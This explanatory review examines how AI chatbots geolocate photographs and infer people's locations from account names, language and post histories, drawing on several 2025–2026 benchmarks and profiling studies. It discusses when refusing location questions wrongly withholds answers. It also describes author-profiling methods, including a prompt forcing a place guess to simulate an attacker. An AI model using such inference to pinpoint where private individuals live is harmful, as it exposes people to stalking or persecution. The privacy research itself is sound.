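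Even in this deliberately sensitive collection, many pictures were suitable for an exact answer. In the researchers' adversarial tests, some models gave an exact location almost every time and were more specific than the annotators allowed on about 61% of the pictures, which implies that the annotators accepted an exact location for roughly 39%. A chatbot that refused every location question would wrongly withhold an answer for all of those, as well as for the pictures where a country or city was acceptable.

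Journalists would lose the most from some of the stricter rules. The guidelines called for chatbots to decline by default to locate pictures of politically sensitive events, unlawful behaviour or children. Fact-checkers often need to locate these pictures. Such a rule would have covered the video of the wrecked school in Minab, whose true location showed that the attack had happened. A refusal would have prevented Grok's false answers about Peshawar and Kabul, but it would also have withheld the correct answer.

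A chatbot can sometimes correct a false claim about where a photograph was taken without naming the true place. For the Glasgow fire, "this isn't Tel Aviv" would have answered the question and revealed almost nothing. That kind of reply may be the best one available for a falsely captioned photograph of protesters. It doesn't help rescuers, who need the actual location, but a privacy rule could lead a chatbot to say less about a picture from a flooded street if it shows a frightened person's face.

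Refusals may also send users to less careful tools. In tests by Grainge and colleagues, several models that anyone can download always answered. The best of them placed 36% of the social-media-like pictures within 1 km, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues note that specialised geolocation tools often require expertise and substantial setup, so a refusal by a popular chatbot can still stop a casual or impulsive user, although a determined one may look elsewhere. The strength of this objection depends on how many users look elsewhere, which is unknown.

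### Is the country enough?

Naming only the country seems to address both concerns, because a country is more likely to be right than a street and less useful for finding a person. Only 28.7% of Ethan's answers fell within 1 km of the true location, but 95.6% fell within 750 km, the customary threshold for country-level accuracy.

But the evidence doesn't always support naming a country, as with the sunny street with the red postbox. Countries also differ too much in size for one rule to protect everybody equally. "Russia" reveals very little about where someone lives, while "Malta" is nearly as precise as the name of a city elsewhere, because Malta's main island is only about 27 km long. Naming a country of any size can also put someone at risk. An activist who has secretly fled abroad may be in danger as soon as her pursuers learn which country she is in, which is why the strictest option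 in Yang and colleagues' test withheld even the country.

For most private homes, naming only the country, if the evidence supports it well, would protect the resident and still give a curious user some information. The chatbot should also explain why it stopped there. It should say "This is in France, and I won't narrow it down because it shows a private home" when it is following a rule, and "This is in France, but I can't tell where" only when the evidence is too weak to narrow the location further.

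## Whether models give signs, scripts and hints their proper weight

The three views differ first on how well chatbots weigh clues. Those who favor giving a best guess assume that a model weighs clues about as well as an expert player. If it doesn't, one prominent sign can put the answer on the wrong continent. Stating uncertainty also requires weighing clues well, since a model that treats a red postbox as near-proof of Britain can't then give Portugal a 40% chance. People who want chatbots to decline more often tend to doubt that they weigh clues well, but a chatbot can decline at the right times only if it can tell a weak clue from a strong one.

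Researchers can measure how much weight a model gives a clue by changing only that clue and measuring how far the answer moves.

### Five versions of the same street

If a model correctly places a street with Dutch-sounding signs in Holland, Michigan, it may have weighed the signs correctly or failed to read them. Researchers can't tell which from one photograph, but they can by comparing the model's answers on several copies with different signs.

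Li and colleagues built SIGNPOST-BENCH, published in August 2026, from such copies. It has 5,111 scenes, each in five versions. The table gives invented examples for a hardware shop in Michigan.

| Version | Text in the scene | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As photographed | "Lakeside Hardware" |
| Text removed | None | A bare shopfront |
| Compatible | Different text that suits the region and language | "Harbor Tools" |
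| Unrelated | Text in another language or script | The Greek word for "umbrella" |
| Conflicting | A real place name from another continent | "Casablanca" |

A small Google model chose up to three pieces of text in each scene and proposed replacements. It usually had the true location, so it could choose a false place that conflicted with it. An image-editing model then removed or repainted the text, changing the rest of the scene as little as possible. Reviewers checked 120 of the edited pictures and could read the new text completely in 105 and partly in the other 15. They rated its naturalness 4 out of 5 on average.

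Li and colleagues then asked 20 models from seven companies for the coordinates of all 25,555 pictures, and told them to guess even if they were unsure.

### What the false signs did

With conflicting text, the median error rose from 282 km to 1,347 km. The share of answers within 25 km of the true place fell from 34.9% to 20.6%, and the share more than 2,500 km away rose from 11.7% to 31.7%.

These figures compare the conflicting version with the original photograph, so they combine two changes. The edit takes away a genuine sign and also adds a false one. The version without text makes it possible to separate the two effects. Li and colleagues score each answer as

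score = 100 × exp(−0.005d)

where d is the error in kilometres. The score halves with every 139 km, which makes it much stricter than the GeoGuessr formula. The table gives averages over the 20 models.

| Version | Average score | Change in average error compared with no text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.1 | |
| Text removed | 37.7 | |
| Compatible | 44.4 | 379 km smaller |
| Unrelated | 30.7 | 959 km larger |
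| Conflicting | 29.9 | 1,577 km larger |

Scores fell by 17.2 points when conflicting text replaced the original, and by 9.4 points when the text was only removed, so more than half of the loss came from the missing genuine sign. All 20 models scored higher with the genuine text than without it. A chatbot that ignored every sign to avoid being misled by false ones would therefore lose a lot of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

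Invented but compatible text recovered 6.7 of the 9.4 points, so much of a sign's value seems to come from its language and regional style. But the model that wrote the replacement signs usually had the name of the true city, so some of them may have contained more specific information.

The unrelated text comes closest to a controlled test of scripts. It named no particular place, yet it lowered the score almost as much as the name of a city on another continent. A Greek word over a shop in Michigan is weak evidence for Greece, because American towns have Greek restaurants and grocers. If a single foreign sign makes the average error 959 km larger than no sign, models probably give scripts too much weight, at least in some pictures.

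Conflicting text also pulled some answers to the false place it named. Li and colleagues could find coordinates for the false place in 1,732 scenes. Between 6.5% and 20.1% of answers for these scenes, depending on the model, fell within 50 km of it. Few would have landed there by chance, since the false place was on another continent.

In one case the original sign read "COURT 8". Without it, Grok 4 answered Washington, D.C., 1,496 km off. When the sign instead read "CENTRE CRT", Grok 4 moved its answer to within 6 km of Centre Court at Wimbledon, more than 7,000 km from the true location. Plenty of tennis clubs have a centre court, and the British spelling is common in many countries, so the sign gave little reason to choose the most famous one.

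Such jumps were the exception for most models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were on average 563 km closer to the false place with conflicting text than without text, but the median shift was about 10 metres. For GPT-5, the average was 876 km and the median about 1 km. The false text made almost no difference to these models' answers in a typical picture, but it determined the answer in a minority. Grok 4 was more easily misled, with a median shift of 725 km.

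### Stronger models and false signs

The models that did best on the original photographs mostly did best on the conflicting ones too, but there were clear exceptions.

| Model | Score on originals | Score with conflicting text | Answers within 50 km of the false place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0 | 44.4 | 8.0% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro, from ByteDance | 61.0 | 39.0 | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 37.0 | 11.6% |
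| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 34.5 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 42.8 | 25.5 | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 38.9 | 29.0 | 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5 | 12.8 | 20.1% |

Seed 2.0 Pro was nearly as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original photographs but chose the false location twice as often. The larger Qwen3-VL model did better than the smaller one on the originals but worse when the signs were false. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore does not reliably predict how it will handle misleading ones.

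It is harder to say how much weight the false signs deserved. In a real photograph, a street sign reading "Rue de Rivoli" is very strong evidence for Paris. Li and colleagues replaced "Lonsdale St" with that name in a scene more than 16,000 km from Paris. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 41 km off when the scene had no text, but it answered Paris when shown the false sign. A careful person who trusted the photograph might have hesitated. The benchmark always counts the sign as wrong, but real street signs are almost always right, so a model could lose points for giving signs a weight that works well on real photographs.

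This defence fails when the model has identified good evidence against the sign. In a picture from Virginia, the edit changed "BEKINS" and "ISUZU" to "Bondi Removals" and "Tata Motors". When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for its evidence, it listed American suburban houses, a left-hand-drive truck and traffic on the right, although Australians drive on the left. The model still reported no conflict between text and scene, relied on the text and answered Sydney, more than 15,700 km away.

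### How strongly a landmark pulls

When a sign changes a model's guess about a location, the change doesn't show how much weight the model gave the sign. If the model gives Virginia 51% and Sydney 49%, a sign that shifts those probabilities only slightly can move the guess from Virginia to Sydney. The change also doesn't show overconfidence, because Li and colleagues' main test asked only for coordinates and didn't record how sure the models were.

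Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, got closer to the weight itself by using a model's internal probabilities. They studied landmarks, such as a copy of the Eiffel Tower in Hangzhou, China, and a Loch Ness Monster statue in Newport, in the United States. A model sees each picture three times, once whole, once with the landmark masked and once with only the landmark. The last view gives the place that the landmark suggests. One of their two measures, "bias harmfulness", is the logarithm of

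(odds of the suggested place against the true place, with the landmark) ÷ (the same odds, without the landmark)

Dividing the model's odds with the landmark visible by its odds with the landmark masked gives the likelihood ratio that the model implicitly assigns to the landmark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of Paris against Hangzhou are 1 to 2 with the tower masked and 4 to 1 with it visible. The model has then treated the tower as 8 times as likely to appear in a picture from Paris as in one from Hangzhou.

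Zhou and colleagues kept 3,000 pictures in which the landmark raised the probability of the place it suggested and shifted the odds away from the true place. The median shift in log odds was 0.28, which is a factor of about 1.3 if they used natural logarithms, as is usual. With only two candidates, a shift of that size would raise the probability of the wrong place from 33% to about 40%, for example. So the landmark often had only a small effect, even though these pictures were selected because it misled the model.

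Because of this selection, the collection can't show how often landmarks mislead models or prove that the models gave them too much weight. Most towers that look like the Eiffel Tower in photographs probably are the Eiffel Tower, so even a perfectly calibrated model would lean towards Paris when shown the copy in Hangzhou. Showing that a model overweights the tower would require comparing the model's implied ratio with how often such towers appear in pictures from each place.

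Other examples from Zhou and colleagues show the model weighing clues well. The Merlion, a statue that symbolises Singapore, pulled the model strongly towards the right answer. For a scene in Ukraine, the model answered Russia when it saw only the landmark or everything except the landmark, but moved away from Russia when it saw the whole picture. The two parts together supported a conclusion that neither supported alone, as the royal cipher and green paint do on an Irish postbox.

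GPT-4o located 30.5% of the 3,000 pictures to within 25 km, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small Alibaba model, located 16.8%. Training the small model to use several parts of a picture raised its share to 27.3%. Before that training, it often got the country right but the city wrong when the misleading feature was a style of building or the language of a sign. One would expect this if the model treated a clue to a region as a clue to a particular city.

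### "I took this photo near X"

Users more often give an honest but vague hint, such as "I took this near Bastille", than paint false signs into their photographs. In *GEOCONTEXT*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how models use such hints. One of the researchers had photographed a building while travelling, and a model had mistaken it for a more famous one a few hundred metres away.

Zhang and Wang chose 109 sites in 30 cities, avoiding the most famous landmarks, and took street-level pictures of them from Mapillary, a volunteer-contributed collection. For each site, they used Wikidata, a public database, to find places up to 6 km away. They sorted these places by distance and by how often locals or tourists would use them to say where they are, which a text-only model rated from 0 to 5. This rating differs from fame. In San Jose, more people read the Wikipedia article on Rosicrucian Park than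 the one on the Municipal Rose Garden, but Zhang and Wang note that nobody finds their way by the park.

In the GeoHint task, a model is given a picture with the sentence "I took this photo near X" and has to name the area and the building. The picture stays the same while X changes, with up to 18 hints per site. The five models tested include Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The table shows how often they answered X for the area or the building.

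| How commonly people use X to say where they are | X is 0.5–1.5 km away | 1.5–3 km | 3–6 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very commonly | 27.3% | 21.0% | 24.9% |
| Sometimes | 27.6% | 23.6% | 26.5% |
| Rarely or never | 27.0% | 21.1% | 21.9% |

The rates barely changed in either direction but varied much more between models, from 12.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 42.3% for the small Qwen3-VL 8B.

The flat rate across distances is partly excusable, because the sentence doesn't give the distance to X, and a model can determine it only by recognising the scene. The farthest hints are also a little unfair, since few people in central Paris would call a place 5 km away "near".

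Zhang and Wang are more critical of the flat rate between well-known and obscure places, because a model can judge from the name how commonly people use it. But it isn't obvious how a model should use that information. A person probably mentions an obscure chapel only when standing close to it but might mention a famous square from much farther away, which would be a reason to give the obscure hint more weight. The flat rate suggests that models ignore this difference, but a model that trusted obscure hints more would have gained nothing in the test, because obscure places were no closer than famous ones within each distance band.

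### What a ratio of 1.00 means

A model that repeats a hint makes a larger error when the hint is farther from the site, so Zhang and Wang divided the model's error by the distance from the site to the hint. If the hint is 2 km from the site, a model that repeats it is also 2 km off, which gives a ratio of 1. If the model's answer is 500 metres off, the ratio is 0.25, and the model has probably used the picture to improve on the hint.

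They also split the sites by how well the models did without any hint. At 65 hard sites, fewer than half of the answers came within 1 km. At the other 44, which were easier to read, at least half did. These are the median ratios:

| Distance from the site to the hint | Hard sites | Easier sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1.5–3 km | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3–6 km | 0.90 | 0.24 |

Zhang and Wang's conclusion that at hard sites "the answer is the hint" is too strong, because the models named the hint in only 29.6% of their answers there. The median ratio of the answer's distance from the site to the hint's distance can be 1.00 even if most answers differ from the hint. For example, if three of ten answers repeat the hint, three are closer to the site than the hint is and four are farther away, the two middle ratios are both 1.00. It is more accurate to say that the typical answer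 was no closer to the site than the user's hint.

If the picture reveals nothing useful, the hint is the only evidence, so it is sensible to rely on it and answer "somewhere near X, but I can't tell where from the picture". Naming X as the building is less sensible, because people who say "near X" usually mean that the picture shows something else. The user may also take the answer as independent support for what they already believed, just as a second chatbot that repeats the same caption seems to confirm the first.

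The hint influenced the models even at the easier sites, where they had better evidence than the hint. Their typical error there grew from 0.54 km with the nearest hints to 0.99 km with the farthest. If the models had relied on the picture alone, the hint's distance would have made no difference. Across all sites, moving the hint from 0.5 km to 6 km away multiplied the error by about 2.8. Zhang and Wang rate this growth on a scale from 0%, for a model that ignores the hint, to 100%, for one that always repeats it. The models scored 47% overall, 57% at the hard sites and 37% at the easier ones.

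A true hint can make a model less accurate. At the easier sites, Gemini 3.6 Flash guessed within 1 km of the right location about 8 percentage points less often with a nearby hint than with none. Two other models also seemed to get worse, until Zhang and Wang corrected for a selection effect. Some sites had counted as easy partly because the models made lucky guesses there without a hint, which inflated the no-hint accuracy. When the researchers used half of the no-hint answers to sort the sites and the other half for the comparison, only Gemini's loss remained clear.

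Weaker models gained from nearby hints. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by about 20 points at the easier sites and 18 at the hard ones. Some of that gain required no skill at reading pictures, because a model could score a correct answer by repeating a hint less than 1 km away.

Although GeoHint asked the models how confident they were in each name, the results above cover only the names and distances. They show how far a hint moves an answer but not whether the model expressed more confidence afterwards.

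### Captions and the pull of Seoul

A caption can give away a picture's location. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) tested the effect of captions with KoreaGEO, a set of 1,080 street views from South Korea. OpenAI's o3 wrote two Korean captions for each picture in the style of a social-media post. One named the place, and the other described the mood without any place names. Ten models then tried to locate each picture without a caption and with each of the two.

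The models came within 20 km for 28% to 42% of the pictures without a caption, and for 67% to 98% with a caption that named the place. The models clearly used the captions, and they were right to, because Wang and colleagues included only true ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would reject a caption that the picture contradicts. Grok's answer about the Glasgow fire shows what could happen if a model relied as heavily on a false caption.

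The vague captions had small and inconsistent effects. For o3, accuracy within 20 km rose from 38.2% to 44.6%, while for GPT-4o mini it fell from 33.6% to 32.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that phrases like "a convenience store near a subway" led some models to match irrelevant details. Such a phrase fits every large Korean city about equally well, so it should hardly change the answers, and for most models it hardly did. o3 wrote the captions with the address in view and may have included subtle information about the place, which could explain its improvement.

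KoreaGEO also shows models giving too much weight to a base rate. A quarter of the pictures came from Seoul, but wrong answers for pictures from all over the country clustered there. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro spread its guesses as widely as if it had named about 33 cities equally often, compared with about four for Qwen2-VL-72B.

A model that habitually guesses one city can look accurate on pictures from that city. On the pictures from Seoul, the small GPT-4.1 nano came within 20 km 96.7% of the time and o3 only 77.8%, although o3 was more accurate across the whole country. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to small models guessing Seoul too often. A user in Seoul who tested GPT-4.1 nano on local streets would trust it too much.

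Wang and colleagues also hid the important text in 120 pictures of shopping and leisure districts. The share of pictures placed within 20 km of the true location fell from 38.3% to 23.3% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 42.5% to 40.8%, or two pictures, for o3. Genuine text helped, as the removal of signs in SIGNPOST-BENCH also showed, and the weaker models seemed to depend on it more in this small sample.

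### Warnings and checklists

Zhang and Wang tested whether a warning in the prompt would lead models to weigh the evidence better. They told the model that the user's hint might be inaccurate and that it should rely mainly on what it could see. They then compared 8,215 pairs of answers, one given with the warning and one without it, with everything else kept the same.

The share of answers that repeated the hint fell from 29.4% to 21.0% at the hard sites and from 18.7% to 12.6% at the easier ones. Accuracy within 1 km rose by 3.94 percentage points at the easier sites, but by only 0.46 points at the hard sites, which is too little to distinguish from chance. A model that relies less on the hint needs other evidence to locate the site, which an unreadable picture doesn't provide.

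At the easier sites, the warning helped most with distant hints, where accuracy rose from 48.2% to 54.2%. It also made answers slightly vaguer, as the share that identified a particular building fell from 27.9% to 24.7% across all sites. The models seem to have become more cautious, which is a reasonable response to doubt about the hint.

The second remedy was a checklist. Before answering, the model had to list visible clues in five categories, writing "not visible" where there were none: infrastructure such as utility poles and bollards, vegetation, architecture, the script of any text, and a last category for terrain, climate, vehicles and road surface. Zhang and Wang ordered the categories by how often champion players cite them. The checklist resembles Kelsey Piper's long prompt for o3.

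The checklist didn't help. In 2,538 pairs of answers from three models at 18 sites, accuracy didn't change at the hard sites and rose by 1.04 points at the easier ones, which could easily be chance. The models filled in the list, and wrote "not visible" in 7% of the categories. They used that option for vegetation in 21% to 30% of cases, but never for architecture. A list of features organizes the evidence, but to weigh each feature the model would need to know how common it is elsewhere, which the list doesn't include.

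Li and colleagues tried something similar on the conflicting signs, with only two models. In the basic prompt, they asked for the visual evidence, the textual evidence, whether the two conflicted, and a location. In a "defence" prompt, they added an instruction about handling such conflicts.

| Model | Conflicts noticed, basic prompt | Conflicts noticed, defence prompt | Score, basic prompt | Score, defence prompt |
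|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2% | 49.0% | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 19.3% | 15.1 | 18.7 |

Each model improved on one measure and got worse on the other. With the defence prompt, Gemini recognised the conflict in the picture of the truck in Virginia and came within 6 km of the true location. It also scored higher on Google street views overall, but lower on Chinese ones from Baidu. A model that notices that a sign and a scene disagree, but can't judge which is wrong, may replace one error with another.

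### Mailboxes, poles and bollards

These experiments don't test the clues that expert players value most. Zhang and Wang's checklist asks about poles and bollards, but they never changed one in a picture. The landmarks that Zhou and colleagues masked include buildings, vegetation and landforms. None of the four studies replaces a mailbox, pole or bollard while keeping the rest of the scene fixed, so they can't show whether a model treats a red pillar box as twice or 200 times as likely in Britain as in Portugal.

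Researchers could use existing methods to test whether a model gives a clue its proper weight. They could take a picture of a street in Lisbon with a red pillar box, make a second version without the box, and record the probability a model gives each country for both versions. The change in the odds between Britain and Portugal would be the weight the model gives the box. They could then count how often red pillar boxes appear in street views from each country, and compare the ratio of those frequencies with the change in the odds. None of the four studies makes that comparison for any clue, so they can show that a sign or a hint misled a model in particular pictures, but not how much weight it should have had.

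## What models infer from account names and language

An account name gives a model less evidence of location than a street photo does. If a model gives too much weight to a Greek shop sign in a photo taken in Michigan, it may still take the American houses into account. To infer where the owner of "solecito_92" lives, it has only the name and background information about the site and the people who choose such names. There is little direct evidence of how well chatbots do this, but researchers have measured several related skills, such as predicting an account's language from its name.

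### The emigrant, the learner, the fan and the joker

A name can reveal something true about its owner without revealing where the owner lives. These four accounts are invented.

| Account name | Owner | What the name reveals |
|---|---|---|
| ania_krakow | A woman from Kraków who has lived in Dublin for ten years | Where she grew up |
| nihongo_benkyou ("Japanese study") | A student in São Paulo | The language he is learning |
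| forza_roma_77 | A football fan in Jakarta | Her team |
| duke_of_luxembourg | A teenager in Ohio | His sense of humour |

A model could interpret all four names correctly and still get every country wrong. The second name may be evidence against Japan, because people who grew up speaking Japanese have little reason to call themselves students of it. A model that only recognises the language would probably move its estimate in the wrong direction.

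A model can easily report its confidence about where someone grew up as confidence about where they live. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly assigns a 90% probability to an account's owner having grown up in Poland, and that 70% of the site's users who grew up there still live there. Ignoring the few people who moved to Poland from elsewhere, the probability that the owner lives there is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, so a model that answers "Poland, 90% sure" is overconfident.

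### Usernames and nationality before chatbots

Jaech and Ostendorf (2015), in *What Your Username Says About You*, tried to predict the language of a tweet from the username alone. An algorithm split each name into recurring pieces, so that "taylorswift13" might become "taylor", "swift" and "13". A classifier then scored each of nine languages by multiplying the language's base rate by the probability of each piece among names from that language. This is the same reasoning as the solecito_92 calculation, but with counts from 430,000 real usernames.

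The best version had an average F1 score of 0.73 on about 110,000 other names. It scored 0.79 for English, 0.68 for Spanish and 0.22 for French. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

The results for French show how a strong clue can still lead to a wrong answer. The classifier's choice of French had a likelihood ratio of about 50, but because only 1.1% of the tweets were in French, that choice was right only 36% of the time. The classifier also found only 16% of the accounts that tweeted in French.

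Some parts of account names were useful for reasons unrelated to ancestry. A tweet was five times more likely to be in Spanish if the account name contained "juan", and five times more likely to be in Portuguese if it contained "bieber", presumably because the Canadian singer had many Brazilian fans on Twitter at the time. If "five times" means five times as probable, "juan" raises the probability of Spanish from 15.1% to about 76%, while "bieber" raises that of Portuguese from 6.2% to only 31%.

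These scores probably overstate how well the method works. Jaech and Ostendorf first removed about 35% of the tweets because two language detectors labeled them differently, and the discarded tweets may have included many from people who mix languages. The test also didn't measure location, since people in Los Angeles tweet in Spanish too.

In a related experiment on guessing gender, the researchers noted that their model was overconfident because it treated the pieces of a name as independent. They corrected this by grouping its predictions by stated probability and replacing each group's probability with its measured accuracy. They could measure accuracy because they had names whose gender was known.

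Knowing where someone has tweeted from doesn't establish their nationality. Quijano and Gil-Herrera (2022), in *Methodological proposal to identify the nationality of Twitter users through Random-Forests*, collected accounts that had posted at least one tweet tagged with a location in Panama, Costa Rica or Nicaragua. Three analysts checked 385 accounts per country by hand, reading each profile and, if necessary, the ten latest tweets. On average, they identified 77.4% of the account owners as nationals of the tagged country.

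The remaining 22.6% were either foreigners or people the analysts couldn't place. The second group often included fan accounts, new or inactive accounts, and those of very young users. If trained people couldn't place some fans after reading their whole profiles, a chatbot given only the username "forza_roma_77" has little basis for a confident answer.

Quijano and Gil-Herrera then trained a classifier on how often accounts retweeted, quoted and replied to one another, without using their names. On average, 91.6% of the accounts it labelled as nationals did belong to nationals. But for Panama it kept only 6,392 of 14,789 accounts, and the study's percentages imply that it discarded about half of the actual Panamanians. The classifier gained accuracy by leaving out doubtful cases. A chatbot can do the same only if it sometimes answers "I can't tell".

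### From a location field to a comment history

Language models identify locations well when users have written down where they are. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, used GPT-4o mini to convert the location field of Twitter profiles into country names. The researchers told the model to answer "NA" if the text wasn't a real place. After they corrected systematic errors, manual checks found 96.4% accuracy for users with an identified country and 95.6% for those without one. The method could still give the wrong country if a user entered a false location, for example if the owner of "duke_of_luxembourg" entered "Luxembourg" but lived elsewhere.

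Author profiling is harder because the model has to infer facts such as location from what people write about other things. According to *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), *Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the risk by showing that a language model could infer a person's location, income and education from their posts in a single pass.

*Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), a paper on preventing such leaks, reproduces a typical prompt. The prompt gives the model the role of an expert investigator in a guessing game and calls for its top three guesses at where a Reddit commenter lives. The commenter supports the football club whose symbol is a wolf with twins (Roma) and misses its former players Totti and De Rossi.

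The comment almost certainly identifies the author's team, but it is much weaker evidence of the author's city. Rome is the obvious guess, but the author also writes "mate", "lads" and "pal", and admires the atmosphere at Anfield, Liverpool's stadium. The author could be an Italian living in England or a Londoner who follows Italian football.

Allowing three guesses can make a model look far more accurate. With the invented figures for solecito_92, a single guess of Mexico would be right 37% of the time, but a list of Mexico, the United States and Spain would include the right country 94% of the time. The 94% doesn't apply to a user who sees only the first country.

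Models can also guess a common country too often. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports 124 guesses that named a country outside the group the study covered. Of these, 98 (79%) named the United States and 15 named the United Kingdom. The pattern resembles the wrong guesses that clustered on Seoul. Guessing the United States may be reasonable for an unknown user of an American website, but it is wrong for a group of people who live elsewhere.

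### GraphProfiler's compulsory place names

Khan and colleagues built GraphProfiler to find out which posts reveal personal information about a user. GPT-4o reads the user's posts one at a time and records clues, such as a mention of rent or a local festival, in a network linked to the original posts. It then answers a separate question about each of eight attributes, including current location. Each answer contains one to three guesses, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and references to the evidence.

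Under the location instructions, the model cannot answer "Unknown" or "Insufficient evidence". It must name a place without words like "possibly", so "Spanish-speaking region" is invalid even when the evidence supports nothing more specific. If the only evidence is a cultural cue, the model must name the country or region "most strongly associated with that cue" and give low confidence. In one example from the prompt, cricket, high-rise buildings and signs of local teaching may together support naming a country or even a city.

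The instruction leaves out the base rate. For solecito_92 it would favour Spain, which was only the third most likely country.

Other instructions in the prompt are more careful. The model must distinguish current residence from birthplace, travel and a favourite team's city, and must not infer a country from English text or ordinary city life. For a user like forza_roma_77, the model would have to disregard Rome because it is only the team's home. But if the posts contained no other clue, the model would still have to name a place, and following the rule about cultural cues, it would choose Italy.

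Khan and colleagues required a guess because they were simulating an attacker, who loses little by trying a doubtful lead, and wanted to know how much a determined profiler could extract. The model could still express doubt through the confidence score, so the forced answer isn't overconfident in itself, but it becomes misleading if someone passes on the place name without the score.

The scoring was also generous. Khan and colleagues counted a correct country as a success even if the true answer was a city, and they instructed the automated judge to grade the best guess when there were several. The confidence score did not affect the grade. Under this scoring, GraphProfiler succeeded 86.7% of the time across all eight attributes, compared with 88.7% for Staab and colleagues' simpler method.

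These figures come from 269 synthetic users with 700 labelled attributes between them. Khan and colleagues also tested real Reddit users, but only for age and sex, so the results don't show how often the system can find where a real person lives.

In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the posts that GraphProfiler had cited, told it not to guess from stereotypes and let it answer "Unknown". It succeeded 58.2% of the time on the synthetic users and 51.9% on the real ones. With the same number of randomly chosen posts, its success rate fell to 4.9% and 7.5%.

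The 7.5% accuracy suggests that the model often answered "Unknown". Half of the questions about real users were about sex, and if it had always guessed, it should have got about half of those right, or 25% of all the questions. GPT-4o seems able to withhold an answer when the posts reveal little and the prompt permits it. It is less clear that it would do so for location, because cultural clues may lead it to guess.

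Khan and colleagues also deleted the cited posts and ran the profiler again. Among synthetic users whose attributes it had inferred correctly, the success rate fell from 100% to 66.4%. Deleting the same number of random posts lowered it to 80.9%. Location was among the attributes with the largest drops, so those guesses depended on particular posts. When a guess stayed correct, other posts may have contained the same information, or the model may have guessed correctly without it. These explanations are hard to tell apart when the model is required to answer.

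### Names, nationality and race

A personal name is often better evidence of ancestry than of residence. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) compared language models with older classifiers on guessing which of 99 nationalities a name suggests. The models could give a ranked list, because a name like "Lee" is common in several countries. The language models were more accurate, and when they guessed the wrong nationality, they more often chose one from the right part of the world.

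Given these near misses, naming a region instead of a country would be useful if the question were about heritage, but it may not help at all if the question is where someone lives. If someone with a Korean name lives in Toronto, "East Asia" is as wrong as "Korea". Inoshita acknowledges that migration and international marriage weaken even the link between a person's name and nationality.

The closest experiment to a test of bare usernames measured age group, gender and race rather than location. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave GPT-5 the usernames and display names of 263 people on X. They asked for one answer for each characteristic and told the model to choose "unknown" if the evidence was insufficient.

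GPT-5 was right about gender 94% of the time, race 69% and age group 35%. It got all three right for only 23% of users. A single confidence score for several inferences can hide which of them is weak. In the paper's example, the model gave its whole answer a confidence of 0.75, although it had described the evidence for race as weak to moderate in its reasoning.

The researchers chose only users who appeared to live in the United States, so the experiment can't measure how well GPT-5 infers location. It does show why ancestry is a poor guide to where someone lives. The researchers classified 53 of the 263 people as Hispanic and 28 as Asian. A chatbot that assumed everyone with a Spanish or Vietnamese surname lived in the country the surname came from would have been wrong about all of them.

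A name can also influence a model's answers to questions unrelated to ancestry. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled the user's race or gender through a first name, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and also used dialect to signal race. The correct advice was the same for everyone, but the signals changed the models' answers.

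Different signals that a user belonged to the same group often had different effects on the answers. Tonneau and colleagues measured how similarly two signals shifted the answers across prompts, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfectly proportional). For race, names and explicit statements scored about 0.84 against each other, but dialect scored only about 0.49 against the other signals. The models were reacting at least partly to the wording itself and not to a fixed idea of who the user was. A model's skill with usernames might therefore be a poor predictor of how it handles regional spelling or slang.

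They also cite Pawar and others (2025) among studies in which a name alone changed how models behaved. Presuming someone's culture from their name could influence a guess about their location, but the two inferences are separate, and neither study measures where users live.

### What a direct test would need

| Work | What the model or classifier received | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
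| Jaech and Ostendorf | Username | Language of a tweet |
| Quijano and Gil-Herrera | Counts of interactions between accounts | Nationality |
| Inoshita | Personal name | Nationality |
| Yang, Yao and colleagues | Username and display name | Age, gender and race |
| Khan and colleagues | Comment history | Current location and seven other attributes |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Request for advice with a signal of race or gender | Change in the advice |

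Researchers do not seem to have published a test of how accurately chatbots infer where an account's owner lives from the username alone. One obstacle is that the researchers would need to know where the owners really live.

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where it infers each account operates, based on IP addresses. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) used these labels to study 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X placed half of them elsewhere, and that half posted 13.1% less after the labels appeared. The study treated the labels as a form of ground truth about location, but did not use them to test chatbots or usernames.

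The labels also contain errors. A VPN, which routes a user's traffic through another computer, can make an account appear to be in the wrong country. X flagged possible VPN use about 27 percentage points more often among the mismatched accounts than among the others. Some users with mismatched accounts may have moved abroad without updating their profiles. Users can also choose to display a region instead of a country. A username test could exclude accounts with region labels or VPN flags, but this might leave out many people who care about privacy.

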